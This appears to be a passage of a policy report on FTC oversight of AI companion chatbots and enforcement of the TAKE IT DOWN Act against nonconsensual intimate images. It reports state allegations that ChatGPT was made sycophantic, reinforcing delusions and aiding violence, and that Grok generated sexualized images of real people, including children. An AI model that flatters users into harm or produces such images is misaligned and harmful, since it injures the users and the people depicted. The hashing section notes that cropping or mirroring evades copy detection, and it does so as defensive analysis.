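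FTC staff found that the deals gave the cloud companies a share of the two developers' revenue, certain rights to be consulted and access to confidential technical information. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' computing services. Staff warned that the deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, and more expensive for the two developers to change partners. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented in part, as the FTC's list of their statements shows.

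The partnerships study suited the FTC's methods better than the chatbot study does. Most of the important facts were in contracts, and both sides of each deal had a copy, so staff could check one company's answers against the other's. They often can't check a chatbot company's account of its safety tests this way, because no one outside the company observed them. The partnerships study was also about competition, so the FTC learned from it how frontier developers pay for their models, but not how to judge whether the models are safe.

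### The complaint about Snap's My AI

The FTC came much closer to a lawsuit over a chatbot in January 2025, four days before the change of administration. It announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department, alleging that Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, posed risks and harms to young users. The investigation grew out of a check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement.

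Khan and the two other Democrats voted for the referral. Ferguson and Holyoak did not take part, and Ferguson opposed the complaint on legal and constitutional grounds. The Justice Department does not appear to have filed the complaint, and the FTC never published it, so outsiders cannot tell whether FTC staff had tested My AI or relied mainly on Snap's documents. Eight months after the referral, the FTC, now led by Ferguson, asked Snap and other companies for information.

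### No report or lawsuit so far

The companies had begun to respond by November 2025, according to *US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy* (Hughes, 2025). In June 2026 Ferguson told MLex (2026) that such studies usually take about five years but that he expected to publish this one "sometime next year", meaning 2027. He said he had chosen only a few companies because he did not want to describe an industry that had already changed. As of early December 2026, the inquiry does not appear to have produced a report, a lawsuit, a consent order or a rule.

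Ferguson wants to finish the study before suing. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he told MLex. He thinks the companies' answers will show what consumers expect from chatbots, which would help the agency judge whether companies' claims are false. But the companies are an odd source for that information, and the FTC could learn more by surveying parents and teenagers itself. The agency also does not need to understand the whole market to check one promise, such as a company's claim that its chatbot blocks sexual conversations with minors.

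The FTC's caution may also reflect its history. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children, and Congress responded by restricting its powers, according to Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026). In the article, Keith Fentonmiller attacks the FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy, which is not about minors, but his constitutional argument could also help companion chatbot companies. He compares chatbots with video games, which the Supreme Court has held to be fully protected speech.

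This defense would be strongest if the FTC tried to dictate what a character may say, and much weaker if it charged a company with making false safety claims or unlawfully collecting children's data. In May 2025, a federal judge in the Setzer case declined to rule at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

### What the states have done

States have moved faster. MLex reported that by June 2026 at least seven states had enacted restrictions on how chatbots interact with minors, and more than 35 had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots. California's law, SB 243, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal messages and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know are minors to take a break. Mills points out that the law also lets injured people sue without waiting for a regulator. In Congress, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously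 approved a bill in April to keep minors off companion chatbots, but committee members expected it to be difficult to pass.

Ferguson hopes that his study will help state legislators as well as Congress. It might be useful in Virginia, where the legislature sent two chatbot bills for further study in 2026 instead of passing them. The *Supplementary Report* (2026) from JCOTS, the state's technology commission, recommends regulating chatbots' design features rather than their content and requiring companies to disclose more, partly to gather evidence. But most states seem unwilling to wait for a federal report.

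State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. Florida's was the first, in June 2026, and Ferguson told MLex that he respected the decision. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts under consumer protection laws. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

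The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. The suits also concern AI agents that can hack, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August, and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, though that could still leave many thousands who use it for something else.

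State consumer protection laws commonly allow penalties for a first violation, which gives the states a financial advantage over the FTC. Levy reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over children's safety on social media. The states will probably have to compare OpenAI's safety claims with its internal tests to prove deception, and the FTC asked for those tests a year earlier. The FTC Act allows the agency to share such material with state law enforcers who agree to keep it confidential, but it is unknown whether any state has asked. On the day the eight states sued, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands in a separate investigation of safety incidents, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

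Character Technologies may not survive in its present form until the FTC's report comes out. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and two days later 40 attorneys general notified the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the notice was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection. The company has more than 20 million monthly users and holds their private conversations, including some with children. It has voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, but the states fear that a buyer could lift those restrictions. FTC consent orders usually bind a company's successors, but the agency has no such order against Character Technologies.

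## What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires of platforms and of the FTC

The FTC has had to adapt its general powers to companion chatbots, but Congress gave it a specific law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, for one kind of harm involving AI. In October 2023, high school students used "nudify" tools to turn ordinary photos of two classmates into fake nudes. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) traces the law to that case and to a hearing where the families asked Congress to act. Senator Ted Cruz and Representative María Elvira Salazar, both Republicans, sponsored the bill. The Senate passed it unanimously on February 13, 2025, and the House passed it 409 to 2 on April 28. President Trump signed it on May 19. Different agencies enforce the Act's criminal ban and its removal duty.

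### The criminal ban

Federal prosecutors enforce the ban on publication, which took effect the day Trump signed the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) counts seven offenses. They differ by whether the picture is real or fake, whether it shows an adult or a minor, and whether the offender published it or only threatened to.

If the picture shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. They must also prove that the adult had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, and that it is not a matter of public concern. A fake must be so realistic that a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a minor.

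The first person convicted under the Act, an Ohio man, used more than 100 AI models to make and spread sexual images of women and minors, according to *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, 2026). He received a 15-year sentence for several crimes, including threats of violence (404 Media, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Department of Justice announced that prosecutors have also seized the domain names of websites that published fake nudes of famous women.

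### Which services are covered platforms

The FTC enforces the removal duty, which began on May 19, 2026 and applies only to covered platforms. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) defines a covered platform as a website, app or online service that serves the public and either "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content", as Instagram and Reddit do, or publishes, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of its business.

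The Act exempts broadband providers and e-mail. It also exempts a service that mainly offers material it has chosen itself, if any chat or comment function merely accompanies that material. This would normally cover a newspaper with comments under its articles or a film streaming service. A site whose business is nonconsensual images cannot use this last exemption.

Congress did not define "primarily", and ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) warns that collaboration tools and hosting services could also be covered. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, think the test applies to each service, not to the company as a whole. On that reading, a shoe company with a public forum where runners post photos would have to run a removal process for the forum, even if it is a tiny part of the business.

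### Which pictures the duty covers

The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a 2022 federal law that lets victims sue the person who disclosed the picture. The picture must show uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus or a "post-pubescent female nipple", or certain sexual acts or bodily fluids. After people used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress others in photos, CyberScoop reported that a fake picture of someone in a bikini may therefore fall outside the Act.

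The Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether platforms must remove fakes. The criminal ban treats "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" as separate offenses, but the removal section mentions only intimate visual depictions. The Congressional Research Service points out that a court might conclude Congress left fakes out on purpose. Fakes are probably covered, however, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The FTC tells businesses that the duty covers both real and AI-made pictures.

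### A request from filing to deadline

Suppose a teacher named Ana learns on a Friday evening that a photo-sharing app is showing a nude picture of her that a former colleague made with AI from her school portrait. She can use the app's removal form even though she has no account, because the Act protects anyone who appears in such a picture.

A valid request must be in writing and contain four things: a signature, such as a typed name; information that lets the platform find the picture, such as a link; a statement that the person depicted believes in good faith that she did not consent to its publication; and contact information, such as an e-mail address. She doesn't have to prove that the picture is fake or swear to anything under penalty of perjury. The platform could treat a request as incomplete if it said only that the picture was "somewhere on your app".

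The form reaches the company at 6 p.m. on Friday. The company must remove the picture "as soon as possible", and no later than 6 p.m. on Sunday, since the Act makes no exception for weekends. On Saturday morning a moderator opens the link, sees nudity and a recognizable face, and takes the picture down. The company must also make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies" by the same deadline. Its software finds three in other accounts, and the moderator removes them.

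On Saturday afternoon the colleague writes to say that Ana had agreed to the picture. The Act doesn't require the company to hear his side. If it keeps the picture down in good faith, based on circumstances that make unlawful publication "apparent", he can't successfully sue it for the removal, even if he later turns out to be right.

It is unclear how closely the moderator should look into such a dispute. According to ZwillGen, a request might be valid once it contains all the required information, or only if the picture really is a nonconsensual intimate image. Under the first reading, the moderator only has to check that the request is complete, while the second requires judgments about consent within two days, and these may depend on private messages the company has never seen. The protection for good-faith removal seems to be meant for companies that have looked at the facts to some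 extent, but it is most certain in easy cases like Ana's, where the company hardly needs it.

The FTC's guidance to businesses goes further than the statute in several places:

| Matter | What the Act requires | What the FTC also advises |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the form | A clear and conspicuous notice in plain language | A way to report directly from the picture, and an easy route for people without accounts |
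| Tracking a request | Nothing | An identifying number, and a message about the outcome |
| Copies | Reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical ones within 48 hours | Sharing digital fingerprints with other platforms |
| New uploads after removal | Nothing explicit | Technology that stops the picture from reappearing |

A platform would not break the Act merely by failing to number the removal requests it receives, but it would have trouble showing when a request arrived and how it responded. The FTC expects platforms to "be prepared to demonstrate compliance" (*Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026).

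### How platforms find copies

Platforms usually search for copies by hashing, which turns a picture into a short string of characters or numbers, called a hash, that identifies it. Hashes are much faster to compare than pictures, and a platform can share a hash without sharing the picture. According to the FTC, StopNCII.org, a free service run by a British helpline, sends participating companies only the hash of a victim's picture.

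An exact hash, such as one made with SHA-256, depends on every byte of the file. Two identical files always have the same hash, and the chance that two different files share one is so small that engineers ignore it. The three copies of Ana's picture were unaltered, so an exact hash would find them. But taking a screenshot of the picture, resizing it or saving it again at lower quality changes the bytes and therefore the entire hash, so a harasser who knows this can defeat the search in seconds.

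A perceptual hash depends on what a picture looks like. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of gray squares, nine across and eight down. It then records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right, which gives eight yes-or-no answers per row and 64 in all. Shrinking or recompressing the picture changes few of these answers, so a platform might count two pictures as a match if no more than six answers differ.

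This method finds many altered copies that an exact hash misses, but cropping or mirroring a picture can still hide a copy. Cropping moves the face and body into different squares, and mirroring reverses most of the comparisons. Different pictures with similar light and dark areas may also match. If the method wrongly matches one picture in ten million, a search through two billion stored pictures will flag about 200 unrelated ones. A moderator could check 200 pictures for one request, but not for thousands of requests a day. Requiring a closer match reduces false matches but misses more altered copies.

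Neither method detects a new picture of the same person. Ana's colleague could generate 50 more fakes, each with its own hash, and Ana would have to find and report them herself.

How thoroughly a platform must search for copies depends on the meaning of "known identical copies". A cropped picture is arguably not identical, in which case matching exact hashes would be enough. "Known" might mean copies the company already knows about, or any copies of a picture it knows about. The FTC prefers the broader meaning and tells platforms that they "must find and remove" duplicates and that victims need not report them. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) calls the meaning of "reasonable efforts" unclear and suggests that companies consider perceptual hashing. This is sensible for a large platform that already uses the technology to find images of child abuse, but a court might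 well accept a manual search from a hobby forum run by two volunteers.

### Why a breach can cost $53,088

Under the Act, a failure to "reasonably comply" with the takedown requirements counts as a violation of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, so the FTC can seek civil penalties for a first breach. It does not have to prove that leaving a reported image online was unfair or deceptive. Because the Act requires only reasonable compliance, a platform that loses one request during a server failure might not be in violation.

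The Act also removes the usual exemption for nonprofits. A charity that runs a public photo archive or a discussion forum has the same duties as Instagram. The provision mentions only nonprofits, so the exemptions for banks and common carriers seem to remain.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). The figure normally rises with inflation each January, but the government cancelled the 2026 increase because a lapse in its funding had left it without price data for October 2025, as set out in OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. If a platform ignored 100 valid requests and each counted as one violation, its greatest exposure would be:

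100 × $53,088 = $5,308,800

The Act does not specify how to count violations. CyberScoop reported that penalties could add up quickly if a platform leaves several copies of the same picture online. If each of the 100 pictures had four copies that the platform could easily have found, and a court counted every picture and copy separately, the maximum penalty would be 500 × $53,088, or $26,544,000. The FTC Act also treats each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation, so ignoring 100 requests for ten days could in theory cost as much as $53,088,000, without counting any copies.

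A court would probably order far less. It has to consider how culpable the company was, whether the company had done this before and whether it can afford to pay. A penalty of $5.3 million would mean little to Meta but could close a small forum. Ana would get none of the penalty. She could try to sue her former colleague under the 2022 law, which allows damages of $150,000, but it is unsettled whether that law covers fakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives her no new right to sue the platform.

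A platform might also try to block an FTC lawsuit by invoking Section 230 of the Communications Act, which protects online services from many claims over what their users post. The Congressional Research Service notes that the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not address this conflict with Section 230. The FTC could answer that Congress must have meant to make an exception, because a removal duty would be nearly pointless if no one could enforce it against platforms. That argument is strong, but a court would have to accept it.

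### When an image generator is covered

The Act governs publishing and removing pictures. It sets no rules for which pictures a developer trains an image model on, how the developer tests the model before release, or which requests the model should refuse. Releasing an untested model that undresses anyone in a photo would not itself breach the removal duty. Making a fake nude and keeping it on one's own computer is also not an offense under the Act, unless the person threatens to publish it.

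According to Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained*, whether an AI service is a covered platform depends more on what users can do with it than on what the company calls it. A chatbot that shows a picture only to the person who requested it is probably not a forum for user-generated content. If the company adds a public gallery where users post pictures and comment on each other's, the gallery may well be one. A downloadable image model that people run on their own computers is a file, and there is no online service through which anyone could request a removal.

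Grok is a harder case because it has often posted the pictures it generated publicly on X. Law professor Ari Waldman argued in Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026) that such a picture "is generated by the platform", so the company could be liable as well as the user. This argument helps anyone who wants to hold xAI responsible for making the picture, but it could weaken the claim that Grok on its own is a forum for *user*-generated content. The distinction matters less for removal, because X as a whole is clearly a forum and the duty applies to any nonconsensual intimate image published there, whether a person or an AI made it.

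A nudify website might fall under the Act's other route, because its regular business is arguably to "make available" nonconsensual intimate images. Its owners could reply that they deliver each picture privately to one customer and publish nothing. Even if the FTC won that argument, removal would achieve little, since the customer would already have the picture and the website could make another.

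The FTC could still challenge such a tool under Section 5, because the Act leaves the agency's other powers intact. The agency set aside the Rytr order because it did not want to condemn a technology for potential misuse, but a product built to make fake nude images of people without their consent has far fewer legitimate uses than a writing assistant. Minnesota banned nudification technology itself, and xAI sued to block the ban in July 2026. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, agrees with xAI that the law is too broad, although he thinks people should shun such apps.

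### Wrongful removals

Critics mainly object that the Act gives platforms a strong incentive to delete lawful pictures. Suppose a moderator thinks a request has a one in ten chance of being genuine, and that the FTC would penalize one wrongful refusal in 100. The expected penalty for leaving the picture up is as much as $53, which is surely more than the platform earns from showing an ordinary photo. Deleting the picture costs almost nothing. A critic quoted by CyberScoop expected platforms to remove anything "that comes down the complaint line".

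The digital rights group EFF objects that the removal duty covers much more than the criminal ban. The removal section has no exception for matters of public concern and doesn't require a fake to look real. Posting a crude satirical drawing of a naked politician would not be a crime under the Act, but the politician could ask a platform to delete it, and the platform might comply without considering whether the law applies. The Act gives the person who posted it no right to file a counter-notice, a formal request to restore the material.

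The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' advocacy group that campaigns against nonconsensual images, called the removal provision "highly susceptible to misuse", according to Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos*. It also feared that the provision would be counterproductive for victims. This could happen if false requests take up moderators' time while real victims wait.

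The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) answers in *TAKE IT DOWN Act Now Law!* that notice and removal already works for copyright. The comparison partly helps the critics, because copyright law provides for counter-notices and makes people who knowingly file false claims liable for damages, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act does neither. But there is a good reason to treat intimate pictures differently. A platform can restore a lawful photo after a few days, but a victim can't reverse the exposure once thousands of strangers have seen the picture. A copyright-style counter-notice could also put the picture back online unless the victim went to court, which many victims can't afford.

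An appeal that kept the picture offline during the review would avoid most of that harm. The Act allows platforms to offer one, and large platforms could do so fairly cheaply. Congress could have required one without weakening the 48-hour limit.

Supporters also think the Act complies with the First Amendment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) calls it narrowly tailored and points out that Congress may already restrict obscenity and speech integral to crime. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Is on Sound Legal Footing* adds that the Act favors no viewpoint, and that victims often censor themselves after such abuse. These arguments are strongest for the criminal ban. The Congressional Research Service found that the highest courts of six states have upheld similar criminal laws, but the federal Act differs from those laws mainly in its removal duty.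 A court could strike down the duty and leave the ban in place.

### Encrypted messages

The Act exempts e-mail but not messaging apps, many of which use end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles a picture so that only the recipients' phones can unscramble it, and the company carrying the message cannot see it. If Ana received the fake in an encrypted chat, she could report it and attach a copy, but the company could not search other people's chats for duplicates. To find them, the app would have to hash every picture on the user's phone before encrypting it and compare the result with a list of hashes of forbidden pictures, and the same system could be used to look for political leaflets.

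An open letter published by the Internet Society told Congress that the bill created "unacceptable risks" by undermining encryption. Public Knowledge considered the threat to encryption one of several fixable flaws. American Action Forum's *Take It Down Act* predicted that the takedown requirement would either be unenforceable in encrypted apps or force them to break their encryption.

Supporters can find a fairly good answer in the Act's wording. It requires only reasonable efforts to find known copies, and a company can hardly know about pictures it cannot see. The duty also applies only to pictures "published" on the platform. In ordinary English, sending a picture to one friend is not publishing it, although one federal court has treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing under a different law. An encrypted group with thousands of members would be a closer case. The FTC has added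 to the uncertainty by listing messaging among the covered services without explaining what an encrypted app should do. The agency could remove much of the risk by stating that the Act does not require companies to scan users' phones.

### Selective enforcement

The FTC chooses which platforms to pursue, and critics fear that it will choose for political reasons. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. Boing Boing's *Congress passes non-consensual image ban Trump says he'll use to censor critics* (2025) took this as a plan for censorship, though Trump may have been partly joking. The concern became more serious once the President could fire FTC commissioners at will.

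An article in Tech Policy Press replies that the Act covers a well-defined kind of picture and does not let officials shield themselves from public debate. An insult, a news report or an unflattering photo of a clothed president falls outside the definition, and the FTC would very likely lose in court if it demanded a penalty for one. But most platforms would rather delete a picture than fight the agency for years, so the definition protects users only if companies are willing to rely on it.

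The FTC could also enforce the Act selectively by not acting against a politically favored platform. Victims cannot sue a platform under the Act, so they could not enforce the 48-hour limit themselves if the FTC declined to act.

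## How the FTC has enforced the TAKE IT DOWN Act since May 2026

As of early December 2026, more than six months after the removal duty began, the FTC does not appear to have filed a complaint or reached a settlement under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It has sent letters, opened a complaint site and advised victims. It also wrote in a 2026 post for businesses that it was "investigating violations", without naming any platform.

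### The letters and the complaint site

In the week before the May 19 deadline, Ferguson sent reminders to 15 companies: Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat, Reddit, Pinterest, Discord, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, the dating companies Bumble and Match Group, the photo host SmugMug and the blogging company Automattic. None was a pornography company. He asked them to number each removal request so that the victim, the platform and the FTC "can ensure they are discussing the same image and request", according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*.

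On May 19 the FTC opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, which accepts complaints about platforms that ignored a valid removal request or have no process for making one (FTC, 2026). The FTC tells victims that a complaint does not take the picture down, because only the platform can do that. Victims have to ask the platform first and go to the FTC if it fails to act.

The next day the agency sent warning letters to 12 websites with "nudify" tools. Chris Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, signed them. In the FTC's 2026 letter template, he wrote that staff had "reason to believe" the recipient was a covered platform and had failed to comply, in particular by giving victims no way to request removal. He added that this was not a formal determination and asked the recipient to reply within 48 hours explaining how it planned to comply. He also cited a 2018 case in which the FTC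 had alleged that disclosing people's intimate images without their consent violated the FTC Act. The agency could therefore use Section 5 of that Act if a court decided that a nudify website was not a covered platform.

The template letter demands that websites comply with the Act. It does not tell them to stop offering the tools, although ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) reported that the letters did. A website could meet the specific complaint by adding a removal form while continuing to make fake nudes. The form might receive few requests, since many victims would never learn which website had made the picture.

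The letters may still help the FTC in court. Mufarrige enclosed a copy of the Act, so a recipient could hardly plead ignorance of the law to escape a civil penalty. If a court counted each day separately, a covered website that went 200 days without a removal process could in theory owe:

200 × $53,088 = $10,617,600

The FTC did not name the 12 websites in its 2026 announcement, so the public cannot check whether they complied.

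Most of the agency's later public actions have been outreach. In September 2026 it published a consumer alert, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and local outlets such as the Hays Post in Kansas carried similar guidance. It also planned a December event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). This outreach is useful because the FTC cannot easily detect a failed takedown request unless the victim reports it.

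### Why there is no case yet

The FTC does not appear to have published how many complaints it has received or which platforms they concern. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether most platforms are complying or the agency is slow to act on violations.

In October 2026 the FTC (2026) sued Digital Forensics for deception, not for violating a platform's duty to remove pictures under the Act. The FTC alleged that the company misled victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate pictures, into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the company's activities.

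Six months is not long for an FTC investigation. The agency's case against the owner of Pornhub grew out of a December 2020 newspaper column and ended in a settlement in September 2025. A case about late removals could also take a long time, because investigators need the company's records. But they can confirm in minutes that a website has no removal form. If some of the 12 nudify websites ignored their letters, they would be the obvious first defendants. Finding out who runs them would probably be harder than proving the violation.

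So far, criminal authorities have taken websites offline, while the FTC's letters have only warned their recipients. By June 2026 the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security had seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, for publishing AI-made sexual images. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by the advocacy group NCOSE, which had briefed the FTC on enforcement before the deadline, lists the seizures alongside the FTC's letters. Because criminal authorities made the seizures, they are not evidence of how well the FTC enforces the removal duty.

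### What an investigation takes

Suppose the fake nude of Ana, the teacher in the earlier example, is still on the photo-sharing app after 48 hours, and she reports the app to the FTC. An FTC employee first has to decide whether the complaint falls under the Act. Some people will complain without having asked the platform to remove anything, and others will report pictures that the Act does not cover, such as a fake in a bikini. The employee also has to look for patterns, because thirty similar complaints about one app are a better reason to open an investigation than any single complaint.

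The investigator then needs to check that Ana's request was complete. If all she saved was a page thanking her for her report, the company may have the only copy of the request. The company might also argue that her link was broken and that the 48 hours began when she sent a working one. Numbering each request and confirming it automatically would settle much of this uncertainty.

It is hard to establish when a company removed a picture. Ana's screenshot can show that the picture was up on Monday morning, but the company may delete it before anyone at the FTC opens the link. The investigator can demand the server logs, which should record when the request arrived and when the picture became unavailable, and check that both entries use the same time zone. A technologist would also test the picture's direct web address, because a platform can remove a post while the image file remains on servers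 that store copies to make pages load faster.

To look for duplicates, the FTC needs the picture or its hash, and the hash is much less sensitive to store. The investigator also has to know when each copy appeared. A copy that was already on the app when Ana filed her request may show that the company did not make reasonable efforts to find it. A copy uploaded a month later may not, because the Act does not explicitly require companies to block new uploads.

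Posing as customers, which FTC staff often do to test a business, works poorly for checking whether a platform removes pictures on time. Staff could not honestly make the required statement about consent for an actor who had agreed to the test, and an AI-generated picture of nobody in particular would not show an identifiable person, as the Act requires. They can test whether the removal request form is easy to find and works without an account. To prove that a platform removes pictures late, they will mostly need evidence from real victims and the company's logs.

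The FTC cannot tell from complaints how often a platform fails, because people whose pictures came down on time have no reason to write to the agency. Suppose a platform's logs list 20,000 valid requests, and a technologist checks a random 400 and finds 12 that the platform handled late. The best estimate is that 3 percent of all the requests, or 600, were late, though the true number is probably between about 350 and 1,000. The maximum penalty for 600 violations would be about $31.9 million. The company would answer that handling 97 percent on time is reasonable compliance, which is all the Act requires. The FTC would have a stronger case if the late requests had something in common, such as coming from people without accounts.

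None of this helps much against an operator the FTC cannot find. The template for the nudify letters has a space for contact information "such as email address", which may be all the FTC has for some of these websites. An operator can use a domain privacy service, rent servers in another country and take payment in cryptocurrency. To identify the operator, investigators would have to demand records from the American companies that deal with the website, such as domain registrars, hosting services and payment processors. Even if they succeeded, the FTC might have trouble collecting a penalty abroad. Cutting the website off from card payments or hosting could do more good than a large unpaid judgment.

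### Who does the work

The FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection is mainly responsible for enforcing the Act. The agency has not made public how many of the bureau's staff work on it or how much help they get from the Office of Technology.

In May 2025, before Trump signed the Act, Ferguson told House appropriators that the FTC would need new computer systems, special investigators and attorneys, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Representative Dave Joyce, who chaired the hearing, also expected the agency to need more staff, CyberScoop reported.

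The FTC then requested $10 million and 19 positions for the Act in its fiscal 2026 budget. But in the same request, it proposed cutting consumer protection overall from 583 positions to 551 and from $213.2 million to $194.6 million. If the 19 positions are among the 551, all other consumer protection work would fall to 532 positions, a loss of 51. Congress approved the total the FTC requested. It is unclear whether the FTC has filled the 19 positions.

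Nineteen people could investigate a few platforms, but they could not study every complaint closely if there were many. If a first review took two hours, all 19 working full time could review about 17,000 complaints a year and would have no time left to build a case. The FTC will probably have to sort complaints largely with software and leave most of them without an individual investigation.

Some of the money is for protecting victims. A month before enforcement began in May 2026, the FTC testified to senators that it was still setting up the infrastructure and safeguards for images victims might need to share. A leak from this system would repeat the harm the Act is meant to stop. If an image shows a child, possessing the file may itself be illegal, so staff cannot handle it like an ordinary screenshot.

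### The Aylo settlement

In September 2025, before the Act's removal duty began, the FTC and Utah's Consumer Protection Division settled with Aylo, the company that runs Pornhub. The agencies alleged that Aylo had hosted thousands of items of child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual pornography while saying it prohibited both. Aylo agreed to make extensive changes to keep such material off its sites and to pay Utah $5 million, plus another $10 million if it broke the order.

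In Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn, who has studied how platforms report child sexual abuse material, argues that the FTC's order requiring Aylo to monitor uploads could help offenders by giving them an argument for excluding evidence. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but usually not by private companies. If a platform chooses to scan its users' files and finds illegal pictures, prosecutors can use them. But if the government requires the scan, the platform may become the government's agent and the scan a warrantless search, so a court could exclude the pictures. Pfefferkorn also suspects that the agency's real aim was to control lawful speech.

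Prosecutors could reply that Aylo agreed to the order, though an agreement backed by a $10 million payment does not look entirely voluntary. A better reply may be that someone who uploads a video publicly has little privacy in it, though this is weaker for files that users keep private. Pfefferkorn's warning that accused offenders "will walk free" is therefore too confident, but the risk is real, and the FTC gains little by taking it if another term would work as well.

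The same problem could arise in a settlement under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The FTC already advises platforms to stop removed pictures from reappearing, but following this advice is voluntary. An order to scan every upload would turn the advice into a requirement. The FTC could avoid most of the problem by ordering a platform to meet the deadline, keep logs of every request and let an outside auditor test a sample, while letting the platform decide how to search. These requirements would also give FTC staff something to check.

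### Grok

The removal duty was not yet in force during the largest known episode of this kind. Around the turn of 2026, X users used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photos of people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis. As Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn recount on Techdirt, Musk himself had Grok put his face on a picture of a man in a bikini, and replied "perfect". After wider criticism, he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer consequences".

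The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) gives an estimate of the output: about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. That is about 190 images a minute. A law that requires each victim to find and report each picture cannot keep up with that rate, and many of the pictures may not have been explicit enough for the Act to cover anyway.

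The FTC could still have investigated xAI or X under Section 5. It usually keeps investigations nonpublic, so the lack of an announcement does not show that it did nothing. X was among the 15 companies that Ferguson wrote to in May.

Other authorities have acted publicly. In January 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI. That same month, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission each opened an investigation of X, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X itself. Victims have also sued. In a July court filing, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) listed private lawsuits against xAI in California and Arkansas, and one by a British member of Parliament. xAI has sued users it accuses of evading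 Grok's safeguards.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota went further than Congress by regulating the tools themselves. Most laws against sexual deepfakes penalize the people who make or share the pictures and not the companies that supply the software, as Fortune (2026) explains. Minnesota and Texas have each tried to reach those companies:

| Law | Who is responsible | What the law targets | What a violation can cost |
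|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Covered platforms | Failure to remove a reported picture within 48 hours | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | Websites, apps and software developers | Letting users make realistic fake nudes of identifiable people, or advertising tools that do | Up to $500,000 per violation |
| Texas's 2025 law | Owners of websites and apps | Nudified images | Damages to the person in the picture |

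Minnesota's legislators passed the ban 197 to 1. The bill was a response to a man who had turned the social media photos of over 80 women he knew into sexual images. The penalties fund services for victims of sexual assault and abuse, according to The Next Web (2026).

xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It did not dispute that Minnesota had an interest in stopping such images, but called the law "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". It also said that its image tool had "rigorous protections" against undressing real people, and that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota to avoid fines, MPR News (2026) reported. If the protections work as well as xAI claims, the law should cost it little, although it could still fear a $500,000 penalty each time a user got around them.

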